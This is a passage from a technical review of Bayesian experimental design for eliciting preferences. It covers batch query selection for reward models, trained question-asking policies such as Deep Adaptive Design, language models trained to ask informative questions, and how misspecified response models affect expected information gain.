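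Their alternative is as fast as taking the highest-scoring questions. It draws questions at random, with probability proportional to the score raised to a power β (not the reliability parameter in the logistic model). A very large β selects the highest-scoring questions, and β = 0 makes the selection random. They reason that today's scores only roughly predict the scores after a few more answers, so the system shouldn't rely on their exact order. In their tests, the method beat taking the highest-scoring questions and was competitive with BatchBALD.

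Random drawing reduces repetition but does not prevent it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are near-copies of one another and score twice as high as the rest. Choosing the 100 highest-scoring pairs would produce a batch made up entirely of near-copies. Random drawing with β = 1 would still produce a batch in which a little under half the pairs are near-copies.

Other methods approximate the joint score. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) builds batches that mix ratings and comparisons. It splits the value of a batch into one term for each subset of its questions and keeps only the terms for small subsets. If we split information this way and keep only the terms for single questions and pairs, we get 0.55 bits for three destination questions, close to the true 0.59, but −1.5 bits for ten. The estimate turns negative because subtracting the overlap between every pair removes the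 same shared information more than once. The approximation therefore suits varied batches better than repetitive ones.

Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2020), in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions*, add several questions at each greedy step before rescoring. Adding ten at a time, for example, builds a batch of 100 in ten rounds of scoring instead of 100. They bound the resulting loss by how far the objective is from being additive across questions. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, adapt edge cutting to neural networks. They draw an edge between two sampled networks only if the networks disagree on enough unlabelled examples. They choose small batches greedily, and for large batches they cluster similar questions and take one from each cluster.

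### Batches of preference comparisons

A system choosing preference queries can look for variety in the prompts as well as in the pairs. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) scores a pair by the reward model's uncertainty plus a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, because choosing by uncertainty alone tends to give redundant pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies Fisher information to the reward model's last layer and reports that comparing replies to different prompts makes labelling much more efficient. With 1,000 prompts and five replies each, allowing these comparisons increases the number of pairs to search from 10,000 to about 12.5 million.

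Schlaginhaufen and colleagues end each batch once the learner has collected enough pairs for the determinant of the information matrix to grow by a fixed factor. People then compare the selected pairs in parallel. Each batch needs more data than the last to achieve the same growth, so the number of batches increases only logarithmically with the length of training.

Batch selection can also include the choice of annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that use a D-optimal criterion to choose each comparison together with the person who will answer it. Most of these methods give each annotator their own reliability β, but many assume it is the same across subjects, so they would treat a good judge of poetry as an equally good judge of code.

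Melikidze and colleagues ran a large test of selection in practice. For each batch of prompts, their system picked one pair of replies per prompt, got a preference label for each pair, and retrained its reward model before the next batch. They then used the finished datasets to train a chatbot with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the average gain over the starting model on four chatbot benchmarks and the gain on one reward-model benchmark.

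| Rule for choosing the pair | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: the pair whose winner is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS: a reply that may be very good against one that may be very bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model's reply against a small model's, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

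The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, the rule conceptually closest to EIG, was no better than random for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better chatbot than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set chosen without active selection.

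The winning rules select pairs with large gaps in quality, even though a label carries little information when the system already expects one reply to win easily. DeltaQwen doesn't ask anyone for labels. These pairs are still useful because DPO trains the chatbot directly on the two replies, so a clear example of good and bad writing helps even if its label was predictable. *Reviving The Classics* instead favours moderate differences in reward, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that near-ties are the most informative. As we saw with the Fisher information, near-ties help only if the replies also differ a good deal in their features.

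The test gives limited evidence about batches for two reasons. The system chose each prompt's pair separately, without scoring the batch as a whole, so any variety in a batch came mainly from the prompts. And a language model judged the replies by rating each one and preferring the one with the higher average rating, so the labels may be more consistent than people's would be.

Another recent test was less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) first selected cases where the chatbot was uncertain, then filtered them by the gap in predicted reward, and found that random selection with the same labelling budget was hard to beat. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that modern models already write varied and relevant candidates, so a random pair of their replies may already be a good question.

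## Learning a question-asking policy in advance

A system that asks a person one question at a time has little time between answers to update its posterior, score the candidate questions and pick one, whereas a company that labels data in batches can spend hours choosing each batch. Amortised design does nearly all of this computation before the first conversation, by training a neural network, the query policy, on simulated conversations. In a real conversation, the network takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question in a single pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained policy can be reused in every later conversation.

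### Training on simulated conversations

Most later work builds on a method that Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, introduced. Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) needs a prior, a response model and the number of questions, T. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a simulated person, θ₀, from the prior.
2. Give the network the history so far, which is empty at first, and take its output as the next question.
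3. Simulate the person's answer with the response model and add it to the history. Return to step 2 until the person has answered T questions.
4. Score the whole conversation by how much it revealed about θ₀.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the score, and start again with a new person.

A more obvious approach would train the network to imitate a greedy system. Every training example would then require a full greedy conversation, with a new posterior and a new search after each answer. DAD avoids this because EIG adds up across questions. The total from T questions is the expected fall in entropy from the prior to the final posterior, so the posteriors in between drop out. If h is the complete history and π is the policy, the total is

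EIG(π) = E[ log p(h | θ₀, π) − log p(h | π) ]

The first probability is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of the T answers given θ₀. The second is the average of that product over all the preferences the person might have had, and the system has to estimate it.

### Telling the person apart from decoys

DAD estimates the average with the contrastive bound from single questions, applied to a whole conversation. The system draws L decoys, θ₁ to θ_L, from the prior and computes how likely each would have been to give the same answers:

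sPCE(π) = E[ log ( (L + 1) · p(h | θ₀, π) / (p(h | θ₀, π) + … + p(h | θ_L, π)) ) ] ≤ EIG(π)

The abbreviation sPCE stands for sequential prior contrastive estimation. Suppose the holiday assistant asks about the destination twice and a beach-lover says "beach" both times, which has probability 0.64. Of two decoys, one is also a beach-lover, who would give the same answers with probability 0.64, and the other is a mountain-lover, who would give them with probability 0.04. The three probabilities sum to 1.32, so the score is log₂(3 × 0.64 / 1.32), or 0.54 bits.

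With a single decoy, the average score over many such conversations is 0.23 bits, half the true value of 0.46, because half the time the decoy has the same preference as the real person. Foster and colleagues prove that the bound rises towards the true value as L grows, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

As with a single question, the score cannot exceed log(L + 1). The real person's probability is one of the L + 1 terms in the denominator, so it is at most their sum, and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most L + 1. Once a conversation has ruled out every decoy, better questions cannot raise its score, so the conversation provides little further signal for training.

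A policy can gain more information than this limit on its training score. Foster and colleagues trained a policy to locate two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements, using 2,000 decoys, which caps the score at 7.6 nats. When they evaluated the finished policy with 500,000 decoys, they found that it gained at least 10.9 nats. Leaving the real person out of the average gives an upper bound, which was 12.4 nats.

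Step 5 also requires calculating how the score changes when the weights change. The system can do this by differentiating through the simulated conversation if the answers are continuous, but not if each answer is a choice between two options. In that case, it can add up the contributions of every possible sequence of answers, which works for ten comparisons (1,024 sequences) but is slow for 20 (about a million). Alternatively, it can use the score-function method, which samples conversations and adjusts the questions so that informative sequences of answers become more likely. Foster and colleagues tried both methods with ten questions and found no meaningful difference.

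### Why the network ignores the order of past questions

The posterior depends only on the product of the answers' probabilities, so the order of the answers doesn't affect it. Foster and colleagues prove that the order therefore doesn't affect the best next question either.

Foster and colleagues design the network so that the order of past questions and answers doesn't affect its next question. An encoder turns each question and its answer into a vector of 16 numbers. The network adds up these vectors over the conversation, and a second part turns the total into the next question. Twenty past questions have about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the network doesn't have to learn from examples that they all call for the same next question. It also accepts histories of any length, because it uses the same encoder at every turn. Foster and colleagues report that this design performs significantly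 better than networks that must learn that order doesn't matter.

The argument assumes that answers are independent given θ. If people get tired, or an early question changes how they understand a later one, the order of the answers carries information that the sum discards.

### How the policy learns to plan ahead

The score covers the whole conversation, so training gives the first question credit for what later questions reveal. In the hotel example, training on the two-question total favours asking about the pool and then the gym, although a different first question is more informative by itself. Training doesn't require a tree of possible futures, because each simulated conversation contains one future, including the policy's later questions.

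Foster and colleagues checked this in a case small enough to compute the best greedy choice exactly. A source lies somewhere on a line, most likely near 0, and the system can take two noisy measurements of its signal. The greedy rule measures at 0 first and is then equally likely to measure to the left or the right. The trained policy measures first at about −0.4 and then to the right of that point. Its first measurement is less informative than the greedy rule's, but its two measurements together are more informative.

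Dynamic programming would find the exact best plan when the computation is feasible. A trained policy only approximates that plan, and how closely depends on the network and how well it is trained.

### Money now or money later

The test closest to preferences asks people questions such as "Would you prefer £70 today, or £100 in 30 days?" Psychologists use these questions to measure how much people discount delayed rewards. In the response model, £100 in D days is worth 100/(1 + kD) pounds today, where k is the person's impatience. A second parameter sets how consistently they choose. Someone with the prior's median k, about 0.014, would value £100 in 30 days at about £70 today, so they would be about equally likely to choose either option in the question above. The policy chooses both the amount offered today and the delay.

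The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the total information from 20 questions, and the computing time needed to choose all of them on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Information (nats) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | 5.02–5.12 | 0.09 seconds |
| Greedy EIG, customised for this problem | 4.45–4.54 | 25 seconds |
| An adaptive rule from psychology | 3.50–3.51 | 0.09 seconds |
| A fixed list, optimised for information | 2.52 | none |
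| A fixed list written by a researcher | 1.86 | none |

DAD quickly moved its questions close to the point where the simulated person was indifferent. Foster and colleagues drew all the simulated participants from the model they had trained the policy on, so the test does not show how well the policy would do with real people.

"Deep Adaptive Design" gives two possible reasons why DAD did better than greedy methods that compute far more during the conversation. The trained policy can plan ahead, and it never has to approximate a posterior, which greedy methods may do badly. The second reason probably matters a good deal. In the test with two hidden sources, a greedy method that approximated its posterior took two and a half hours to choose 30 measurements, compared with 0.05 seconds for DAD, and gained 8.8 to 9.1 nats, no more than a fixed list of measurements optimised in advance. The comparisons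 therefore don't show how much of DAD's lead comes from planning.

### Removing the restrictions

DAD requires a formula for the probability of each answer, answers that are independent given θ, and questions described by continuous variables. Later methods relax these requirements.

A designer may be able to simulate replies without being able to compute their probabilities. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy from simulated replies alone. A second network learns to score how well a person and a conversation match, and this score replaces the likelihood in the contrastive bound. The method also drops the independence requirement and still picks each question in milliseconds, but it needs a differentiable simulator. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) removes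 the need for differentiability by using reinforcement learning, and reports results competitive with the alternatives on three benchmarks.

Training can adjust the amount in a money question slightly, say from £70 to £71, but it can't make such small adjustments when the questions compare products from a fixed list, such as a shop's cameras. *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding the best policy reduces to solving a Markov decision process, the kind of problem that reinforcement learning solves. Reinforcement learning can handle discrete choices and doesn't need a differentiable model. The method was also intended to explore the possible questions more widely than earlier policies did.

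Their version gives the learner a reward after every question instead of one score at the end. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, restate the reward for question t, which amounts to

r_t = log [ p(y_t | θ₀, q_t) · S_{t−1} / S_t ]

S_t is the probability of all the answers so far, summed over the real person and the L decoys, so S₀ is L + 1. Adding the rewards cancels every S except the first and last, which leaves the sPCE score for the whole conversation.

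In the earlier example with two decoys, S falls from 3 to 1.8 to 1.32. The reward is 0.415 bits for the first "beach" and 0.126 for the second, which add up to the same 0.54. Another network, called a critic, estimates future rewards, so a question with a low immediate reward can still score well.

### Refining the policy during the conversation

A fixed policy has to work for every possible history, though each real conversation follows only one. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses some computing time during the conversation to continue training the policy network. After a set number of questions, it estimates the posterior from the real answers, then trains the network on simulated people drawn from that posterior, for the remaining questions only. The decoys also come from the posterior, so the log(L + 1) limit then applies only to the information still to be gained.

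In a test with one hidden source and ten measurements, updating the policy once, after the sixth measurement, raised the total expected information gain from between 7.04 and 7.09 nats to at least 7.76. In the money test, an update after ten questions, using 1% of the original training steps, raised it from about 4.8 to 6.7. Updates helped most just past the midpoint, when the system had enough answers to learn from and enough questions left for the update to matter. Hedman and colleagues estimated the updated policy's results from only 16 simulated conversations, compared with 2,048 for the fixed policy.

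In the source test, about a minute of extra computation already gave a clear improvement. A shopper would not wait a minute between two questions, but a survey split over two sessions could run the computation between them.

### Policies for choosing and recommending

A policy trained on EIG, like EIG itself, does not account for what the information will be used for. If the holiday assistant may ask three questions, the most informative plan uses one of them to ask about the seat. The booking is then worth 8, compared with 8.96 if all three questions are about the destination.

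The designer can fix this by changing step 4 of the training loop to score the value of the final decision instead of the information gained. The simulation specifies the person's true preferences, so the system can calculate how much they would have liked the recommendation. Hedman and colleagues credit *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang et al., 2024) with extending trained policies to such downstream tasks.

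Even with a policy trained for decisions, the holiday assistant still has to turn the answers into a booking after the last question, and this normally requires a posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites two methods, ALINE and JADAI, that jointly learn to choose the data and to do the Bayesian inference, so neither step requires a long computation during use.

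*PABBO* (2025) applies the idea to preferential Bayesian optimisation, the search for a person's favourite option by comparisons. The standard approach fits a Gaussian process after every answer and then maximises a score such as EUBO. PABBO instead trains a transformer to score candidate pairs directly. Reinforcement learning trains the part that scores pairs. To keep training stable, a second part learns to predict which option in a pair the person prefers. Because PABBO scores a list of candidates, it doesn't need continuous questions as DAD does, but the list still has to contain a good pair.

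### Training language models to ask

BED-LLM improves a language model's questions by computing EIG at every turn. The computation can instead be done during training, with the information gain as a reward. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues did this for Twenty Questions with a method called ASIG, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). The model continues a game eight times from the same position, and training then makes the questions that scored above the group's average more likely.

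The score has two parts. The first is the EIG of the next question, computed from the model's own list of candidates, as in BED-LLM. The second covers the next three turns and gives 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for any other turn. Hartmann and colleagues found that the untrained model rarely guessed, so they began with the second part alone and added EIG halfway through training.

They trained two open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories and tested them on animals and plants, which were not among them. ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger model's by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. It beat BED-LLM in two of the four combinations of model and category, and games ran 25 to 36 times faster.

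Hartmann and colleagues also tested the models on MediQ, a simulated medical interview, without further training. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger model's from 54.1% to 54.2%, so the skill transferred weakly at best.

ASIG computes its reward from the candidates and answer probabilities of the model in training, so the reward is subject to the weaknesses of language models' beliefs. AR-BED, a method by Kriz and colleagues, instead uses a fixed list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 supplies the probability that the answer for each animal would be "yes", "no" or "maybe". Its policy is a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, which writes out its reasoning before each question. AR-BED outperformed BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories, including some it had not trained on.

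With a finite list, training can average the reward over every animal and every answer, as the definition of EIG requires, instead of using the information gained from a single answer. Averaging raised the share of animal games solved from 34.0% to 43.3%, but lowered the share for celebrities, a category not used in training, from 23.3% to 17.3%.

After separate training on games about diseases, AR-BED's questions led to the right answer in 94.7% of 95 MediQ skin cases, compared with 90.5% for the base model, and in 90.2% of 92 cases from other specialties, compared with 84.8%. Those gains are four and five extra cases, and the standard errors are 2 to 4 points.

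In these tests, AR-BED took 39 seconds per game and BED-LLM took 2,376, but such ratios depend heavily on the implementation. In the original tests by Choudhury and colleagues, BED-LLM took only about six times as long as plain prompting.

None of these tests involved a person's preferences. Questions about animals and diseases mostly have factual answers, but training a policy to ask about taste requires a simulator of how people with different tastes would reply.

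### People the simulation left out

A policy is trained only on people simulated from its prior. Hedman and colleagues trained DAD to find a hidden source, then moved the sources away from where the training prior had put them. As the shift grew, the information DAD gained fell to essentially zero. The mid-course update kept the gain above zero at every shift they tried because it let the system respond to the real data. A greedy system with the same wrong prior would also choose poorly at first, but it recomputes its beliefs after every answer, while a fixed network may be given a history unlike any in its training. Wrong response models cause further problems for every method in this report.

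The AR-BED tests include a similar failure. Kriz and colleagues trained one version on 100 mammals and another on 100 animals of all kinds, then asked both to identify animals. The mammal version solved 16.7% of the games, while the broader version solved 41.3%. Asking "Is it a mammal?" had earned the mammal version no reward in training, because the answer was always "yes". It also did worse than the broader version when the target was a mammal, which suggests that varied training helps even with familiar cases.

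A shop that trains its policy on past customers could make the same mistake with a new group. A broad prior remedies this, but it gives the network more kinds of conversation to learn.

### Conversations of a different length

A policy is trained for a fixed number of questions, and the best plan depends on that number. When Foster and colleagues trained DAD for 30 measurements of the hidden sources, it still beat the alternatives when used for other numbers of measurements. The mismatch did more harm in the money test, where Hedman and colleagues trained a policy for 20 questions and used it for 40. From the 16th question to the end, DAD gained at most 1.0 nat, whereas a policy updated after 8 and 16 questions gained at least 4.2.

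Ending early can also lose information, since a policy that plans ahead may give up information now for more later. Kriz and colleagues built a test with 32 diseases and 24 medical tests, of which only eight are informative for any one patient. One further test reveals which eight, but gives no information about the disease. A policy trained to look one step ahead skipped that test, and a policy trained to look two steps ahead took it first.

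| Tests taken | One-step policy, correct diagnoses | Two-step policy, correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

These figures come from one training run per policy. If customers often leave after a question or two, a designer should simulate this in training so that the policy learns to ask questions that are useful early on.

### When training is worth it

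The money policy took 100,000 training steps with 500 simulated people in each, or 50 million conversations of 20 questions. Hedman and colleagues found that updating a policy during use can replace much of the advance training. In the source test, 10,000 steps in advance and 2,500 during use did as well as 50,000 in advance, provided the update came after the third measurement. AR-BED's 250 training steps took 47 seconds each, about 3.3 hours in total, or roughly as long as five games of BED-LLM in Kriz and colleagues' timing. That total excludes the GPT-5 calls used to prepare the training games.

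Training can also end with a poor policy. In another preference test by Hedman and colleagues, simulated people made ten comparisons, each between two baskets of goods, on a sliding scale. Many answers fall at the ends of the scale, which creates local peaks in the objective where training gets stuck.

| Method | Information (nats), lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.5 |
| A fixed list | 9.3–11.2 |
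| DAD | 10.2–11.5 |
| Greedy EIG | 13.3 |
| DAD with one update after five questions | 13.9–14.6 |

Greedy selection beat the fixed policy here. The updated policy scored highest, but the greedy result has a standard error of about 1 nat, so the updated policy and greedy selection may be equally good.

Elsewhere, greedy selection came close to the trained policies. In a test where the system chooses when to count infections in an epidemic, DAD gained 2.11 nats and a greedy method gained 2.08, with a standard error of 0.03. The greedy method took 32 minutes per run, so the reason to use DAD there is its speed.

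In Twenty Questions, training AR-BED to look two questions ahead instead of one increased the information gained over the next three questions by about 0.012 nats per question. A typical question gives 0.33 nats. Planning ahead can help more when some questions are useful only as preparation for others, as in the disease test.

Speed matters less when the reward model is small. A computer can score all of OPEN's comparisons in a fraction of a second, so a trained policy would save no noticeable time there and would be worth training only if it asked better questions.

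## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

A trained policy can fail with people unlike those in its simulations. Every score in the earlier sections has a similar weakness, because each averages over answers that the system's own model predicts. If the prior or the response model is wrong, the system can learn little from a high-scoring question, or learn something false.

Suppose the holiday assistant assumes that people name the trip they prefer 80% of the time, but this person does so only 60% of the time. The assistant asks about the destination three times and hears "beach" every time. Under its model, the weights for beach and mountain are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so it is 98.5% sure of the beach. With the correct reliability, the weights are 0.216 and 0.064, and it should be 77% sure.

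| | Assumed (80% reliable) | Actual (60% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one answer | 0.278 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Value of the booking after one answer | 8 | 6 |
| Belief after three answers of "beach" | 98.5% | 77% |
| Chance that three answers agree | 52% | 28% |

Asking still improves the booking, from 5 to 6, because the named trip is more likely to be the right one at any reliability above 50%. But it makes the assistant's beliefs less accurate. After one answer, the assistant expects its average logarithmic score to rise from −1 to −0.722. In fact it gives the true trip a probability of 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so its average score falls to −1.12.

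Overconfidence harms the person when there is a safer option. Suppose the assistant could also book a trip worth 7 to everybody. After one answer, it would reject that trip for one that it values at 8 but that is really worth 6. A wrong reliability can also change which question the assistant asks. If it assumed a reliability of 90%, it would calculate an EIG of 0.531 bits for the destination question and prefer it to the swimming question, which has an EIG of 0.311 bits.

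### Features the model leaves out

Suppose a person likes formal replies and doesn't care about length, but the reward model's only feature is length. In random pairs, the longer reply is the more formal one about half the time, so the model correctly learns that length doesn't matter. A system that looks for informative pairs picks replies that differ a lot in length, and in its pool these might be long, formal reports paired with short, casual messages.

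For example, a person may care about formality but not length, while the model includes only length. If the longer reply in each pair has 300 more words and is one unit more formal, which is worth 1 to the person, they pick it 73% of the time (at β = 1). The model fits this with a value of 0.33 per 100 words. For two equally formal replies that differ by 600 words, it then predicts that the person will pick the longer one 88% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

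Even when the model includes all the right features, the person may not have been thinking about some of them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a person first shows a robot how to do a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and may pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. A prior fitted to those demonstrations is then misleading about how much that distance matters to the person, and the robot uses its early questions to correct the error. The paper's remedy is to use the nearly flat prior described earlier for any feature that the demonstrations covered poorly. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard prior.

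### Answers that depend on wording and order

Two wordings of a question have the same EIG if the response model does not distinguish them, so EIG did not reflect the confusion that OPEN's feature codes caused.

*Asking Smarter Questions* models one effect of a question's wording by giving each feature its own reliability in the response model. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. It then sets the reliability of all the other features to zero for that answer. In a user study, the explanations and the flatter prior each significantly improved the reward that the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. But if the person ignores the instruction and still chooses partly by how close the cup comes to the laptop, the robot will attribute that choice to the features it asked about. The simulations did not test this case, because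 the simulated people always followed the instruction exactly.

Answers can also depend on earlier answers. Suppose the person names the right trip 80% of the time, as the assistant assumes, but repeats the first answer to seem consistent. Three answers of "beach" then justify only 80% confidence in the beach trip, but the assistant reports 98.5% because it assumes that errors are independent.

Some people also work out what they think while answering. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied judgments such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated people who changed their preferences after the first few comparisons by simplifying them, adding considerations or replacing them altogether. With few features, BALD recovered and soon gave better predictions than random questions. With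 many features and a drastic change, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on answers from before the change.

### Questions that people skip

Long or difficult questions are often the most informative if people answer them, but fewer people do. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study surveys that estimate what share of the public would choose each of several products. Each question shows some of the products and asks for a favourite. They multiply the EIG of a question by the probability of getting a reply:

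effective EIG(q) = P(reply to q) · EIG(q)

For each number of products shown, the system estimates the probability of a reply from the share of people who have answered questions of that size so far. For example, a question worth 0.9 bits that 40% of people answer scores 0.36, and one worth 0.5 bits that 90% answer scores 0.45. A skipped question leaves the system's beliefs unchanged.

Fukuda and Inoue simulated a survey with seven products, which allow 120 possible questions, and ran it for 100 rounds.

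| Rule for choosing questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.01304 |
| EIG | 0.01519 |
| Effective EIG, scoring every question | 0.01192 |
| Effective EIG, scoring 80 of the 120 | 0.01171 |

Plain EIG did 16% worse than random questions, and effective EIG did about 9% better. Fukuda and Inoue treat the difference between the last two rows as insignificant. They report a single error for each rule, without its variation between runs, so the 9% may also be unreliable.

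Effective EIG is ordinary EIG with "no reply" as one of the possible answers, provided that skipping is unrelated to preferences. Otherwise, a skip is evidence about what the person prefers. For example, if beach-lovers and mountain-lovers are equally common, but 20% of beach-lovers and 60% of mountain-lovers skip the destination question, somebody who skips it is 75% likely to prefer the mountains. A system that ignores the skip would keep that probability at 50%. A survey that ignores such skips would underestimate the demand for mountain trips, however many people it asked.

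### Chosen questions can do worse than random ones

A wrong model can do more harm when it also chooses the questions than when they are chosen at random. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using simulated choices between a gamble and a sure outcome of no change. The system could ask about 200 gambles and had to predict choices on all of them. It assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability.

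When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, questions chosen by EIG led to good predictions sooner than random questions did. The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes how people choose between gambles, with settings that expected utility theory could not reproduce. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, the questions chosen by EIG led to worse predictions than random questions did. The loss was generally larger when the assumed theory was further from the truth.

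Random questions lead a wrong model to its best overall fit across all the gambles. Questions chosen for expected information gain concentrate on a few kinds of gamble, so the model fits those and can be badly off on the others. More answers do not fix this, because the system keeps asking about the same kinds.

In tests by Keswani and colleagues, actively chosen questions usually lost their advantage over random ones when the model was wrong, but did no worse. When they fitted a linear model to people who decided by a small decision tree, or who considered different features, active and random questions did about equally well if the mismatch was large. Noise alone did less harm. BALD still beat random questions when people erred more often on close pairs, as in the logistic model. When the preferences themselves varied from answer to answer, BALD beat random questions only if the variation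 was small.

### Learning how reliable the person is

The most direct way to correct a wrong assumption about reliability is to include reliability in θ. Suppose the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to be 80% or 60% reliable. After three answers of "beach", its belief in the beach is 91%, which is closer to the correct 77% than the earlier 98.5%. Because the answers agree, its belief in the higher reliability also rises from 50% to 65%.

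One drawback is that each answer gives less information about the destination. The first now gives 0.119 bits instead of 0.278. Reliability also takes many answers to learn. Two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time at 80% reliability and 52% at 60%, so it takes about 35 repeated questions for the gap to exceed two standard errors. A company can collect those from its annotators, but a shop can't ask one customer that often. The remedy also backfires with a person who repeats the first answer to seem consistent, because the assistant takes the repetition as a sign of reliability.

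A simpler version is to assume more noise than seems likely. In a separate regression test by Sloman and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed the disadvantage of chosen questions. Keeping the original questions and changing only the assumed noise worked almost as well, so the benefit came almost entirely from more cautious predictions rather than better questions. The drawback is that the same number of answers supports weaker conclusions.

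### Preparing for the worst nearby prior

A designer who doubts the assumed prior can score each question by its lowest EIG under any prior within some distance of the assumed one. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, introduce this approach with two blood tests that are equally informative if half of all patients have the condition. One test has the same error rates as the swimming question, to which every beach-lover and half of the mountain-lovers say yes. The other has the same error rates as a destination question that people answer correctly 81.6% of the time. At even odds, each question has an EIG of 0.311 bits.

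On average, the swimming question yields 0.415 bits from a beach-lover and 0.208 from a mountain-lover, while the destination question yields 0.311 from either. If mountain-lovers might make up as much as 60% of people, the swimming question could be worth as little as 0.4 × 0.415 + 0.6 × 0.208 = 0.291 bits, so a cautious assistant asks about the destination. This estimate ignores how the frequency of each answer changes with the share of mountain-lovers. The exact values at 60% are 0.281 bits for the swimming question and 0.300 for the destination question, so the destination question is still better.

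Go and Isaac use the same shortcut in general. Let dᵢ be the contribution of sampled person i, and let ε be the largest KL divergence allowed between the true prior and the assumed one. The robust score is

max over λ > 0 of −λε − λ · log [ (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/λ) ]

with natural logarithms. The formula gives more weight to the people whose answers would teach least. It reuses numbers that many EIG estimators already produce, so it takes little extra computation. The designer does have to choose ε, and the method treats the response model as certain, so it would not help the assistant that mistakes 60% reliability for 80%.

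### Giving each answer less weight

Abdulsamad and colleagues allow the response model to be wrong as well. They imagine an opponent who replaces the assumed joint distribution of preferences and answers with the least informative one within a given KL divergence. The best reply to this opponent is to weaken every answer before applying Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y, q) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, q)^α

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α guards against a larger error in the model. With α = 0.5, three answers of "beach" give a belief of 89%. With α = 0.29, they give the correct 77%. But if the person is 80% reliable, α = 0.29 discards most of the information in their answers, and "beach" must lead by about ten answers instead of three before the assistant is 98% sure.

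The matching score for choosing questions is Sibson's α-mutual information, which equals EIG at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the destination question's score falls from 0.278 bits to 0.152. The seat question still scores 1 bit because the assistant has assumed that nobody ever answers it wrongly. The opponent can make likely answers rarer and rare answers likelier, but it can't introduce answers that the assistant has assumed are impossible. A designer who uses this method should never assume an error rate of zero.

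Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of two product variants, where the results varied more than the model assumed. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the best design had an average error of 0.106, barely better than 0.109 for random designs. With α = 0.115, the average error fell to 0.071 for the best design and 0.090 for random designs. Even smaller values of α raised the error again. In a regression problem, the method made little difference: the best designs had errors of 0.257 with ordinary updating and 0.247 with the most cautious α. The researchers call α a subjective choice, to be made before any data arrive.

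Raising the response model to a power is one kind of generalised Bayesian update. Other kinds replace the log-probability of an answer with a different measure of how badly θ fits it, which can limit the effect of one mistaken reply. The designer then has to choose that measure as well as its weight.

### Other measures of how far beliefs move

EIG uses KL divergence to measure how far beliefs move, and KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities. If the model says that people almost never give an answer but they do give it, the ratio can be very large. *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) uses distances without ratios, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move times how far it moves. In the destination question, 0.3 of the probability moves if the person is 80% reliable and 0.1 if they are 60% reliable. Assuming 80%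 when the person is 60% reliable therefore inflates this score threefold, compared with nearly tenfold for EIG.

For some of these distances, the error in the score is provably at most proportional to the error in the assumed answer probabilities. For the Wasserstein distance, this bound requires further conditions on how rare extreme preferences are. EIG has no comparable guarantee.

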